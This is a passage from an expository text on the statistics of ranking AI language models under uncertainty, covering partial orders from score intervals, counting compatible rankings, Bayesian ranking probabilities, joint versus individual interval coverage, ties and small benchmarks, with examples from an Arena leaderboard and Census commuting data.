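*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It lets a model's score vary with the prompt, and puts one model above another only if its score is higher on every prompt in a chosen domain, such as medicine. The algorithm estimates each model's smallest lead over each other model across the domain, then simulates the random error in these comparisons to set a threshold that accounts for testing all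 the pairs at once. Pairs whose lead exceeds the threshold go into the diagram. The algorithm then recalculates the threshold for the remaining pairs, which can lower it because there are fewer comparisons, and repeats this until no new pairs pass. The paper proves that, as the data grows, the true ranking is a linear extension of the diagram with at least the stated probability.

In an example with 20 simulated models at the 90% level, the order diagram has one model in the top row, seven in the middle and twelve at the bottom. Every model ranks above all those in lower rows, so the possible ranks, from top to bottom, are 1, 2–8 and 9–20. This still leaves 7! × 12!, or about 2.4 trillion, compatible rankings, roughly one in a million of all possible orders.

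The simulated scores put the 20 models in the same strict order on every prompt, so the unordered pairs are due entirely to limited data. With real models, a pair may also be unordered because one model is better on some prompts and worse on others. More data would never connect such a pair, and it looks the same in the diagram as a pair with too little data.

Wang and colleagues tested five older models on four medical subjects from MMLU, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o mini did best in all four. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 dominated Alpaca in anatomy and clinical knowledge, but Alpaca did well in college biology. They drew a separate diagram for each subject. If Alpaca really overtakes one of the others in biology, a single diagram for all four subjects would have to leave that pair unordered.

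Later work on prompt-dependent scores does not always include an order diagram. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the rank-range formula to ten models, using votes from Arena, and print tables of ranges. For prompts tagged only as "specificity", Grok-4's range contains only rank 1. For prompts tagged only as maths, Qwen-Max has the best estimated rank, but six of the ten models have ranges that include first place. A reader can't safely rebuild a partial order from these tables, because the ranges come from differences between pairs of models rather than separate score intervals, and the 95% guarantee applies to each range individually. Khosravi and Huo's method also reports the certified pairs, from which a reader can work out the ranges, top groups and tiers.

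### Choosing a single model

People can use these summaries to choose a model without a complete ranking or a single winner. Someone who wants the model that voters like best needs to know only which models could be first. In the Arena table there are three, and the order of the other several hundred is irrelevant.

The buyer can then choose among the three on other grounds. Muse Wonder costs \$4 per million tokens of input and \$20 per million tokens of output, twice as much as either Google model, and has a lower rating. The votes don't determine which of the two Google models is better, and their prices are the same. A table with a single winner would hide the third-best system in a hypothetical case from *Statistical multi-metric evaluation*, where that system needs much less computing power than the best two and isn't significantly different from them.

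A small advantage can be worth having even if it isn't statistically significant. If two models cost the same and are equally convenient, the sensible choice is the one with the higher score. A leaderboard should therefore keep showing its estimated order, as Arena does, next to the list of models that could be first.

Wang and colleagues also offer a separate test of whether one particular model is among the best $K$. It can give a sharper answer than the full diagram because, with 20 models, it has to allow for errors in only 19 comparisons instead of 190. But the user has to choose the model before seeing the results. Testing the table's leader on the same data loses the guarantee, because the leader is likely to be a model whose score was too high by chance.

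## Counting compatible rankings and the question of probability

A single number could tell readers how uncertain a whole ranking is. Rising proposes the share of all possible rankings that the intervals leave open. If the partial order on $p$ models has $e$ linear extensions, the measure is

$$\frac{e}{p!}$$

The share is 1 if every interval overlaps every other, and $1/p!$ if only one ranking is compatible. For the five Arena models it is 20/120, or one sixth. The share is also the chance that a random shuffle of the models respects every certified pair.

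### Counting by removing the last model

The last model in a compatible ranking can't have any model below it in the partial order. Removing it leaves a compatible ranking of the other models. To count all the rankings, remove each possible last model in turn and add up the counts for what remains:

$$e(P) = \sum_{x} e(P - x)$$

Here $P$ is the partial order, $x$ runs over the models with none below them, and $P - x$ is the order without $x$. A single model has one ranking. Chan and Pak (2023) state the same rule for models with none above them in their survey, *Linear extensions of finite posets*.

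Take models A, B, D and E from the earlier five-interval example. A is above D and E, B is above E, and the other three pairs are unordered. The count builds up from the smaller sets:

| Models to rank | Possible last models | Number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A, D | D | 1 |
| A, B, D | B or D | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A, B, E | E | 2 |
| A, B, D, E | D or E | 2 + 3 = 5 |

These are the five orders listed earlier: ABDE, ABED, ADBE, BADE and BAED. The calculation uses the count for A and B twice, so storing it saves work. A program needs to store one count for each set of models that could fill the top places. Only 8 of the 16 subsets qualify, including the empty set, because D can't be in such a set without A, and E can't be in one without both A and B.

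If no pair is ordered, all $2^p$ subsets qualify, which is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for 51 items. With help from Claude and ChatGPT, Oka (2026) found an exact method whose running time grows roughly as $1.791^p$, described in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$*. This answers a question open since 2013, but the growth is still exponential.

### Why counting is hard

Finding one compatible ranking is easy, since the published one will do, but counting them all is hard. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Eiben, Ganian and colleagues explain in *Counting Linear Extensions* (2018) that no method can therefore be fast on every partial order unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

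But that result covers partial orders in general, and score intervals produce only interval orders. Chan and Pak were not aware of any study of the counting problem for interval orders, or of any conjecture that it is #P-complete. *Hardness of Counting Orderings* (Arenas, Schild and Subercaseaux, 2026) shows that counting remains #P-complete for some very restricted orders, including those with no chain of three elements. Not all of those orders are interval orders, so the result doesn't settle the interval-order case.

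*On finite width questionable representations of orders* (2019) shows that a simple series of additions and multiplications is enough to count the linear extensions of any interval order that breaks down completely under the two splitting rules described below. Eiben and colleagues use a graph that links every pair of items whose order is undetermined. They show that counting is manageable if the graph has a small treewidth, which measures how tangled it is. For intervals, the treewidth is one less than the largest number of intervals that share a point on the scale. A long leaderboard is therefore manageable if its models are well spread out, but the middle of Arena's table is crowded. One Amazon model there has an interval that overlaps those of 52 others.

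### Splitting the leaderboard

If every model in one group is above every model in another, any compatible ranking of the first group can go on top of any compatible ranking of the second, so the total number of rankings is the product of the two counts. Rising finds every such split by sorting the intervals by lower endpoint and working upward, tracking the highest upper endpoint so far. A new group starts whenever the next interval's lower endpoint is above that highest upper endpoint.

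A second rule applies when no model in one group is ordered relative to any model in the other, so the two groups' rankings can interleave freely. If the groups have $m$ and $n$ models, the total count is the product of their separate counts times $\binom{m+n}{m}$, the number of ways to choose places for the first group. The earlier count of 4 × 5 = 20 for the five Arena models follows from this rule, with Muse Wonder as a group of one.

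Neither rule can split the four-model order above. It is the smallest pattern that resists both.

Splitting still helps with a larger table that contains such patterns. In Arena's mid-November top ten, the two Google models are above the models in places 4 to 10, and Muse Wonder, in third, is above only those in places 9 and 10. Without Muse Wonder, the table splits into groups of two and seven, which gives $2! \times 7! = 10{,}080$ rankings. Muse Wonder can go anywhere above whichever of the ninth- and tenth-placed models ranks higher, which leaves three to eight positions depending on the ranking, and $4\frac{2}{3}$ on average. The top ten therefore has $10{,}080 \times 4\frac{2}{3} = 47{,}040$ compatible rankings, or 1.3% of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

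### Estimating the count by sampling

When exact counting takes too long, an estimate is usually good enough. Rising uses Adaptive Relaxation Monte Carlo, a method that Topi Talvitie and colleagues published in 2018. It drops some of the certified pairs until the rankings compatible with the remaining order are easy to count, draws random rankings from this looser order, and checks how many satisfy the dropped pairs. In the four-model example, dropping "B above E" leaves eight rankings. Five of them put B above E, so the sampled share should be close to 5/8, and multiplying it by 8 gives an estimate close to 5.

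The user chooses an error factor and a failure probability in advance. The running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Rising reports that on small partial orders the method is often faster than methods with better theoretical running times.

Other methods use a random walk through the compatible rankings. The walk starts at the published ranking. Each step picks two neighbours at random and swaps them with probability one half, but never swaps a certified pair. After enough steps, all compatible rankings are almost equally likely. The number of steps proven to be enough was once proportional to $p^6 \log p$. According to Chan and Pak, later work reduced it to $p^3 \log p$, which is the best possible for some orders.

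Samples from the walk can also give a count. In the four-model example, three of the five rankings put A above B. Two of those three put B above D, and one of those two puts D above E, leaving only ABDE. That ranking is therefore $\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{5}$ of the total, so there are five rankings. With a larger order, the sampler estimates each share in turn.

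### Commuting times in 51 states and districts

Rising applied these methods to the Census Bureau's average commuting times for 2011, covering the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The intervals had at least 90% joint coverage, and the order split into four groups:

| Group, shortest commutes first | Members | Compatible rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Wyoming | 9 | 24,192 |
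| All other states | 38 | About $1.07 \times 10^{22}$ |
| District of Columbia, New Jersey | 2 | 2 |
| Maryland, New York | 2 | 2 |
| Overall | 51 | About $1.03 \times 10^{27}$ |

Rising's table gives the second group 37 members, but the accompanying list has 38, the number needed for a total of 51. Only the second group required an estimate. Rising set the method to come within 1% of the true count with at least 99.5% probability. Estimating the count for all the states together took just over a second on an ordinary computer.

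The data are compatible with $1.03 \times 10^{27}$ rankings, a share of $6.65 \times 10^{-40}$ of all possible rankings. They identify the nine places with the shortest commutes and the four with the longest, but leave much of the order among the 38 in between undetermined. Either number alone is misleading, because the count is so large that the data seem to determine almost nothing about the order, and the share is so small that they seem to determine almost everything.

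The count and the share both depend heavily on the number of models. If all we know about a leaderboard is that every model in the top half is above every model in the bottom half, then 10 models have 14,400 compatible rankings, or 0.4% of all possible rankings. With 100 models, the count is about $9 \times 10^{128}$ and the share about $10^{-29}$. The larger leaderboard therefore looks far more uncertain by the count and far less uncertain by the share, although the data establish the same kind of fact about both.

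The count of compatible rankings is easier to interpret on a logarithmic scale. If we could compare any two states' average commutes without error, finishing the ranking would take at least 90 comparisons in the worst case, because 90 is the base-2 logarithm of the count, rounded up. Without the survey, it would take at least 220, so the survey reduces the minimum by about 60%. The minimum is a realistic guide to the work involved, since Oka notes that a number of comparisons proportional to the logarithm is always enough.

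### The share of certified pairs

A simpler measure is the share of pairs whose order the data establish. A program can calculate it exactly just by comparing endpoints, and it changes little with the size of the imaginary two-part leaderboard: 25 of 45 pairs with 10 models (56%), and 2,500 of 4,950 with 100 (51%). Here are the real examples:

| Ranking | Share of rankings still compatible | Certified pairs |
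|---|---|---|
| Five Arena models | 17% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Arena's top ten | 1.3% | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| Commuting times | $6.65 \times 10^{-40}$ | At least 534 of 1,275 (42%) |

The share of compatible rankings for ten Arena models is less than a tenth of the share for five, even though the intervals order a slightly smaller proportion of the pairs. The commuting figure is too low because it counts only pairs in different groups, and the two larger groups also contain certified pairs.

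A ranking can put each unordered pair in either order, so $k$ unordered pairs allow at most $2^k$ rankings. They often allow far fewer, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

The share of certified pairs also has a weakness, because it counts all pairs equally. For example, three different orders on four models each have three certified pairs out of six. If one model is above the other three, the winner is known and six rankings remain. If three models form a chain and the fourth is unordered relative to all three, only four rankings remain, but two models could be first. The order on A, B, D and E has five rankings and also two possible winners. Adding obviously weak models to a leaderboard can also raise the share without providing any information about the order at the top.

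### Possible does not mean equally likely

It is a mistake to treat every compatible ranking as equally likely. Muse Wonder is first in 4 of the 20 compatible rankings of the five Arena models, but that does not mean it has a 20% chance of being the best. An example with two models shows why.

Suppose models A and B have independent score estimates with the same standard error $\sigma$, A's estimate is higher, and their 95% intervals barely overlap. Each interval extends $1.96\sigma$ on either side of its estimate, so the estimates are about $3.92\sigma$ apart. Both orders are compatible with the intervals, and weighting the two orders equally gives each a probability of 50%.

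Now assume instead that the errors are normal and that, before the test, every true score was equally plausible (a flat prior). After the test, each true score has a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between the true scores, $\theta_A - \theta_B$, is then normal with mean $3.92\sigma$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$,

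$$P(\theta_A > \theta_B) = \Phi\left(\frac{3.92\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi(2.77) \approx 0.997$$

A, the higher scorer, is better with a probability of about 99.7%. For A to be worse, its estimate would have to be too high and the other's too low, by a combined total of almost four standard errors. If the estimates were half as far apart, the probability would be 92%, and it falls to 50% only when they are equal. Equal weighting gives 50% in all these cases because it depends only on whether the intervals overlap.

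Under the same assumptions, Muse Wonder's chance of being the best of the five Arena models is under 0.3%. It would have to beat at least Gemini 4 Argon, whose rating is 11 points higher, or 2.76 standard errors of the difference. The figure would change if the errors in the ratings were correlated, but 20% is far too high.

Probabilities based on equal weighting are also hard to compute. Chan and Pak note that finding the share of linear extensions in which one element precedes another is as hard as counting all the linear extensions.

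Equal weighting makes sense in some cases. Jiang (2024), in *Bayesian Inference on Partial Orders from Random Rank-Order Data*, describes models in which the partial order is hidden and each observed ranking is a random linear extension of it. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the recorded steps of AI agents, where the hidden order shows which steps had to come before others. If the process chooses among the valid sequences uniformly at random, each has probability $1/e$. This reasoning doesn't apply to a leaderboard, because its models have one true order and no random process chose it from the compatible rankings.

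### Putting probabilities on rankings

Soliman and Ilyas anticipated the problem in their work on search results. They give each item a probability density over its interval, which describes how plausible the different scores are, and assume that the scores are independent. The probability of a ranking is then the total probability of all the score combinations that produce it. For the order 1, 2, …, $p$ from highest to lowest,

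$$P(1, 2, \ldots, p) = \int_{x_1 > x_2 > \cdots > x_p} f_1(x_1) \cdots f_p(x_p)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_p$$

where $f_i$ is the density for item $i$. In one of their examples, three apartments have scores spread evenly over 0–100, 40–60 and 30–70. All three intervals overlap and are centred on 50, so all six orders are possible, and equal weighting would give each about 17%. The actual probabilities range from 5% to 25%. The two orders that put the first apartment in the middle are unlikely, because its score would have to land in the usually narrow gap between the other two.

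Probabilities can also show which parts of a ranking are secure. In another example from Soliman and Ilyas, six items have seven compatible rankings, with probabilities from about 1% to 42%. The most likely ordering of the top three has a probability of only 44%, but there is a 94% probability that the same three items take the top three places in any order. A program can estimate these probabilities by repeatedly drawing a score for each item, sorting the scores, and counting how often each result occurs.

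This approach doesn't carry over directly to confidence intervals, because they don't specify a probability density over the values they contain. Spreading the probability evenly over two barely overlapping intervals would make the higher scorer better with almost 100% probability, compared with 99.7% under the normal model and 50% if the two compatible rankings are weighted equally. The intervals are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the added assumptions.

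A Bayesian analysis makes those assumptions explicit. It combines a prior distribution for the true scores, a model of how the scores produce the test results, and the data into a posterior distribution. Sorting the scores in each of many random draws from the posterior gives a ranking per draw, and the share of draws that give a particular ranking estimates its probability. Each draw contains a score for every AI model, so the analysis can allow for related errors, which separate intervals ignore.

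But the probability depends on the prior. If the analyst believes that the models' true scores cluster around a common average, with a standard deviation equal to the test's standard error $\sigma$, each estimate moves halfway towards that average, because part of any unusually high or low score is probably luck. In the two-model example, the expected difference falls to $1.96\sigma$ and its variance to $\sigma^2$. The probability that A is better becomes $\Phi(1.96)$, or 97.5%, so the chance that the published order is wrong rises from 0.3% to 2.5% with the same data.

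Jiang warns against giving every partial order the same prior probability when there are many items. Nearly all large partial orders have just three levels, so this prior, though it looks neutral, amounts to a strong belief in a three-level hierarchy.

### When a set is the better report

Someone choosing a model usually needs probabilities. A 0.3% chance that Muse Wonder is the best is very different from a 20% chance, but the list of compatible rankings doesn't distinguish between them. A posterior can also give a shorter list. In the six-item example, the four most likely rankings have a combined probability of 96%, so a 95% list could leave out the other three.

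A set is more suitable when readers don't share a prior. Developers of rival models are unlikely to agree on how plausible a large gap was before the test, but they can all check whether two intervals overlap. The set also serves a different purpose by showing which rankings the data rule out at a stated error rate. The two approaches are compatible. Rising points out that if the intervals jointly contain the true scores with 95% posterior probability, the set of linear extensions contains the true ranking with at least that probability.

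The set of compatible rankings can also be more robust than a probability when the error bars are too small. Suppose the real standard error in the two-model example is twice the reported one, perhaps because the calculation left out variation from prompt wording. Under the flat prior, the chance that the lower scorer is better rises from the published 0.3% to 8%. The interval method left the pair unordered, so its report is still correct. If the intervals had been a little further apart, the same mistake would have led the method to falsely certify an order.

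## How often the set contains the true ranking

If every score interval contains its model's true score, the set of compatible rankings contains the true ranking. Intervals with 95% joint coverage therefore give the set at least a 95% chance of containing the true ranking. Most leaderboards instead print intervals that each have 95% coverage individually. The chance can then be almost 100% or almost zero, depending on how many models there are and how far apart their true scores are.

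### The coverage theorem

Rising's proof starts with the case where every interval contains its model's true score. Picking the true score from each interval and sorting these scores gives the true ranking, so the true ranking is compatible with the intervals. All the intervals are correct with at least 95% probability, so the set contains the true ranking with at least that probability.

The same guarantee covers everything that follows from the set, so with at least 95% probability, all the certified pairs, rank ranges and tiers are correct at the same time. The guarantee holds for a single look at the data, so a leaderboard that people check every day needs a stronger one.

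The set can also contain the true ranking when some intervals are wrong. It leaves the true ranking out only if the intervals put some model A above a model B whose true score $\theta_B$ is higher than A's. We can call this a false order. If both intervals were correct, then

$$\theta_A \ge L_A > U_B \ge \theta_B$$

which contradicts the assumption that B is better. A false order therefore requires A's interval to be too high or B's to be too low. Errors in the same direction are often harmless. Suppose three models have true scores of 70%, 75% and 80%, but the test happened to be easy and their intervals are 71–77%, 76–82% and 81–87%. All three intervals are wrong. The only pair they order is the third model above the first, which is right, so the true ranking is still in the set.

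### Individual and joint intervals

The Bonferroni adjustment is the simplest way to get joint coverage. It gives each model an equal share of the permitted 5% error. The chance that at least one interval misses its model's true score is at most the sum of these shares, 5%, even if the models' errors are related.

The adjustment widens the intervals only slowly as the number of models grows. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while the adjusted interval extends 2.58 with five models and 3.02 with 20. Even with 427 models, the number on Arena's text leaderboard, it extends 3.85, which makes it about twice as wide as the usual interval.

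Arena's rank spread uses confidence intervals that are not adjusted for the number of models. Arena defines the spread in terms of all the models' intervals and mentions no such adjustment. The documentation of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software behind the leaderboards, includes a sample output that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124.07, a variance of 10.85 and an interval of 1117.61–1130.53. The margin on each side is 6.46, which equals $1.96\sqrt{10.85}$, the margin of an individual 95% interval.

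Arena's founders built their approximate ranking from a joint confidence set (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). They noted that correcting the intervals to hold jointly is "technically required", because the ranking depends on all the scores, but that it makes the intervals more conservative, so they showed both corrected and uncorrected intervals. In their simulations, the uncorrected intervals had coverage close to the intended level, regardless of the number of models. But this was how often each interval contained its own model's true score, which is little evidence that a whole ranking is right.

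Their correction was much more conservative than Bonferroni's. It used a chi-square region, an ellipsoid that contains all the true scores at once. With 50 models, the standard formula for such a region extends each model's interval about 8.1 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.3 for Bonferroni.

An adjustment makes a large difference at the top of Arena's table. In the mid-November example, the printed intervals for the top five models certified four pairs and allowed 20 rankings. Those five models are in the example because of their results, so the adjustment has to cover all 427. The intervals become:

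| Model | Printed interval | Bonferroni interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1516–1536 | 1506–1546 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1517–1527 | 1512–1532 |
| Muse Wonder | 1505–1517 | 1499–1523 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1501–1513 | 1495–1519 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1500–1508 | 1496–1512 |

Three of the four pairs are no longer certified. The rounded figures are too coarse to show whether the fourth, Argon above Fable 5, still is. The number of compatible rankings rises from 20 to 60 if that pair remains certified, or to all 120 otherwise.

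Bonferroni intervals can be wider than necessary, and methods that test pairs of models directly lose less precision. Neuhof and Benjamini applied such tests, with Holm's correction, to 45 models in a public set of Arena votes. Compared with Arena's rank spread, the corrected range was the same for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Most of the wider ranges were only one or two places wider. The guarantee applies to each model's range individually, so it is weaker than joint coverage.

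### Equally good models

Suppose $k$ models are equally good, their scores have independent, normal errors with the same standard error $\sigma$, and a leaderboard gives each an individual 95% interval. Any order that the intervals certify is then false. The highest-scoring model's interval starts $1.96\sigma$ below its score, and the lowest-scoring model's interval ends $1.96\sigma$ above its score. The first is wholly above the second when

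$$x_{\max} - x_{\min} > 3.92\sigma$$

So a false order appears exactly when the range of the scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors. *Tables of Range and Studentized Range* (Harter, 1960) gives the distribution of the range for samples of up to 100. The range exceeds 3.86 standard errors 5% of the time with five models, and 4.03 with six. Since 3.92 lies between these cutoffs, the chance of a false order is below 5% with five or fewer models and above 5% with six or more.

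For any $k$, the probability that no false order appears is

$$k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,[\Phi(z + 3.92) - \Phi(z)]^{k-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. Here $z$ is the error of the lowest-scoring model, in standard errors. Each of the other $k - 1$ models must score above it by no more than 3.92 standard errors, and any of the $k$ models could be the lowest. The results are:

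| Equally good models | All intervals correct | At least one false order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 77% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 60% | 15% |
| 20 | 36% | 38% |
| 50 | 8% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98% |

With only a few models, the overlap rule produces false orders much less often than the individual intervals' error rates suggest. With two models, at least one interval is wrong 10% of the time, but a false order appears only 0.6% of the time, because it requires large errors in opposite directions. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models, so this advantage disappears as more models are added.

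If the models differ by a tiny amount instead of being exactly equal, a certified order has an even chance of being right. The probability that the set excludes the true ranking is then between half the figure in the last column and the full figure, which is 19% to 38% with 20 models.

Bonferroni intervals are wider than they need to be to protect the ranking. With 20 equally good models, they produce a false order less than 0.4% of the time. Intervals of 2.51 standard errors on each side would be enough to keep that chance at 5%, because the range of the 20 scores exceeds 5.01 standard errors 5% of the time. They would also be enough if the models differed in quality, since a real gap makes a false order less likely. These narrower intervals protect the ranking even though they don't have 95% joint coverage, but this result assumes equal standard errors and independent scores.

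Unequal standard errors make individual intervals riskier. For two equally good models, the gap needed for a false order is

$$\frac{1.96(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

standard errors of the difference. This is 2.77 when $\sigma_A = \sigma_B$, but only 2.15 when one is ten times the other, which raises the chance of a false order from 0.6% to 3.2%. In the extreme case where each model's standard error is far larger than the previous model's, three equally good models already produce a false order almost 10% of the time.

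Testing every model on the same questions makes a false order less likely. An unusually easy set of questions tends to raise every model's score, so the gaps between models vary less than the scores do. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models' errors, the chance of a false order among 20 equally good models falls from 38% to below 2%.

### Why the true ranking survives in Rising's simulations

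Rising's simulations look much more reassuring than these figures. The first covered 20 settings, pairing five combinations of means and standard deviations with four kinds of interval (90% or 95%, with or without a Bonferroni adjustment). Each setting had 1,000 trials, and each trial drew 30 observations from each of five normal distributions. The set contained the true ranking in every trial. The sets were also small, with a median of fewer than six of the 120 possible rankings in every setting.

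But the true means were so far apart that the method would almost never give a false order. The hardest pair to separate had means of 11.0 and 11.2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. With 30 observations each, the standard error of the difference is 0.093, so the means are just over two standard errors apart. For 90% intervals to give a false order, the sample means would have to fall in the wrong order and far enough apart that their intervals don't overlap. That takes an error of about 4.1 standard errors of the difference, which would occur only once in tens of thousands of trials.

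In a second simulation, Rising used the combination containing that pair, with unadjusted 95% intervals, and varied the standard deviations. Quadrupling them increased the median set size to 24 of the 120 possible rankings, and the reported coverage was still 100%.

The third simulation was a harder test, with 1,000 means at the integers from 1 to 1,000, a variance of 2 and 30 observations for each mean. Rising used unadjusted intervals at levels from 90% down to 10%. The set contained the true ranking in practically every trial, although the chance that all 1,000 independent intervals are correct is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$ even at the 90% level.

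The spacing explains this result too. The standard error of each mean is $\sqrt{2/30} = 0.258$, so neighbouring means are 3.9 standard errors apart. If each interval extends $z$ standard errors on either side, the probability that one particular pair of neighbours comes out in the wrong order is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1 + 2z \times 0.258}{\sqrt{2} \times 0.258}\right)$$

At the 90% level, this is about 1 in 5 million. There are 999 pairs of neighbours, so a false order is unlikely anywhere in the table. Treating the pairs as independent and ignoring means that are further apart gives predictions very close to Rising's results:

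| Level of each interval | Predicted coverage of the true ranking | Coverage in Rising's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 89% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 17% | 18% |

With 1,000 equally good models, by contrast, 95% intervals would almost certainly produce a false order. The method is the same in both cases, and only the gaps between the true scores differ.

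Real leaderboards fall somewhere in between. If 427 models had equal standard errors, independent errors and true scores spaced half a standard error apart, their individual 95% intervals would produce about 0.5 false orders on average. Nearly three-quarters of these would be between neighbours in the true ranking, so someone who chose the wrong model of the pair would get one only slightly worse. But a single false order is enough to exclude the true ranking from the set.

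### When models are truly tied

Rising assumes that no two true scores are equal. If two models' true scores tie exactly, there is no single true ranking, and collecting more data never settles their order.

The coverage theorem still holds when models tie, provided we count every way of breaking the ties as a true ranking. Suppose the partial order is correct, meaning that it puts A above B only if $\theta_A > \theta_B$. Then no certified pair is tied, so any ranking that puts better models above worse ones agrees with every certified pair, however it breaks ties, and is therefore a linear extension. If three models tie for second place and two others tie for seventh, the set contains all $3! \times 2! = 12$ ways of breaking the ties. Intervals with 95% joint coverage produce a correct partial order at least 95% of the time, so the set contains all 12 rankings at once with at least that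 probability.

Rank ranges need a similar change. Neuhof and Benjamini give a tied model a set of true ranks instead of a single rank. If two models tie for first place, each has the true ranks 1 and 2, and its rank interval is correct only if it contains both ranks.

Adding test items does not reduce the risk of false orders among tied models. It reduces the random differences between their scores, but it shortens the intervals by the same proportion. Twenty tied models with independent errors have a 38% chance of a false order whether the test has 500 items or 500,000. If the models really differ, however slightly, enough items will make a false order very unlikely.

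A common way of computing rank intervals fails badly with ties. The bootstrap draws a new set of items from the existing ones, with replacement, and ranks the models again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ranks becomes its interval. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this method in simulations with 10 or 30 models and 10 or 200 observations per model, creating ties by replacing some of the true scores with their average. They compared it with intervals from pairwise tests:

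| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Pairwise tests | 99.9% | 98.4% |

These figures are the average share of models whose rank interval was correct. The chance that all the intervals were correct at once cannot be higher.

The bootstrap fails because it resamples around the observed scores, and so treats chance gaps between tied models as real. Suppose ten models are tied. Their observed scores will typically spread over about 3.1 standard errors. The lowest-scoring model then overtakes the highest in only about 1.5% of bootstrap samples, and it comes first even less often, because it must also overtake the other eight. A 95% interval includes a rank at the edge of the distribution only if that rank occurs in at least 2.5% of samples. The model's interval therefore excludes first place, even though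 first place is one of its true ranks.

This problem comes from bootstrapping the ranks and doesn't rule out using the bootstrap for score intervals. Chiang and colleagues considered using it that way for Arena's ratings, but chose a formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena also lists switching from the bootstrap to a formula as one reason its current software is faster.

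### Benchmarks with few items

The coverage theorem assumes that the intervals have their stated coverage. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent marks has an approximately normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this interval works for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred, where they found that it is usually far too short.

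The usual standard error formula can separate two models too readily. Suppose one model solves all 30 items on a test and another solves 26. The formula gives the first model a standard error of zero because all its marks are the same, so its interval is a single point at 100%. The second model's interval is 74.5–98.8%, which puts the first model above it. Exact intervals, which use the binomial distribution of the number of correct answers instead of a normal approximation, are 88–100% for the first model and 69–96% for the second. These overlap, so the order is undetermined.

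A model with a true score of 95% will solve all 30 items about 21% of the time. The usual interval then misses the true score because the estimated standard error is zero. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains this model's true score only 78% of the time. A Bonferroni adjustment doesn't help with perfect scores, since it only multiplies the zero standard error by a larger number.

Exact intervals with a Bonferroni adjustment satisfy the theorem's condition for any number of independent items. On a small test, however, the intervals are so wide that only large score differences establish which of two models ranks higher. With 20 models and 30 items, the adjusted interval for a perfect score runs from 80% to 100%. It lies entirely above another model's interval only if that model solved 16 items or fewer.

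Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, developed a more general method that treats the data as generated from the true scores and random noise with a known distribution. The method simulates the noise and keeps every ranking that is consistent with the data under some plausible value of the noise. They prove that this set contains the true ranking with at least the stated probability at any sample size. Like Rising, they assume that no true scores are tied.

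One application ranks groups by a quantile, such as the 75th percentile, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Each observation has a 75% chance of falling below the true 75th percentile, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. The method uses this distribution to choose two observations from the sorted sample that have the true percentile between them with a known probability. To get 95% joint coverage for $k$ independent groups, it gives each group's interval a coverage of $0.95^{1/k}$, which is 99.7% for 16 groups.

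In a simulation with 16 groups of 100 observations each, the 95% sets contained the true ranks of all 16 groups in 97.6% of 1,000 repetitions. The ranges were wide, however, with an average length of 9.4 places in a table of 16.

The method can give narrower ranges of ranks than a bootstrap when there is little data. Chandra and Xie ranked ten jokes using people's favourites from every possible group of three. With ten people, the method gave one joke a range of 2–6, while a bootstrap of the differences between jokes gave it 2–9. With 80 people, the two methods gave similar ranges. Nobody can use real data like these to check how often either method covers the true ranking, because the jokes' true ranks are unknown.

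Quantiles are useful for measurements such as the time a model takes on a task, but not for pass-or-fail marks, whose 75th percentile can only be 0 or 1. The quantile method also assumes that the groups are independent, which is doubtful when all the models attempt the same items. For an ordinary benchmark with few items, exact binomial intervals with a Bonferroni adjustment are the simpler choice, because the adjustment remains valid when the models' errors are related.

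## Models scored on the same questions: comparing pairs directly

Score intervals remain valid when models answer the same items, but they leave out how the scores vary together. An easy or hard set of items raises or lowers all the scores, so the gap between two models can be much more certain than either score. Models with overlapping intervals may therefore still have a clear order.

### Why overlap can hide a difference

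Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 367 | 33 | 400 |
| A wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

A scores 80% and B scores 77%. Their 95% intervals are 76.5–83.5% and 73.3–80.7%, so the interval method leaves the pair unordered.

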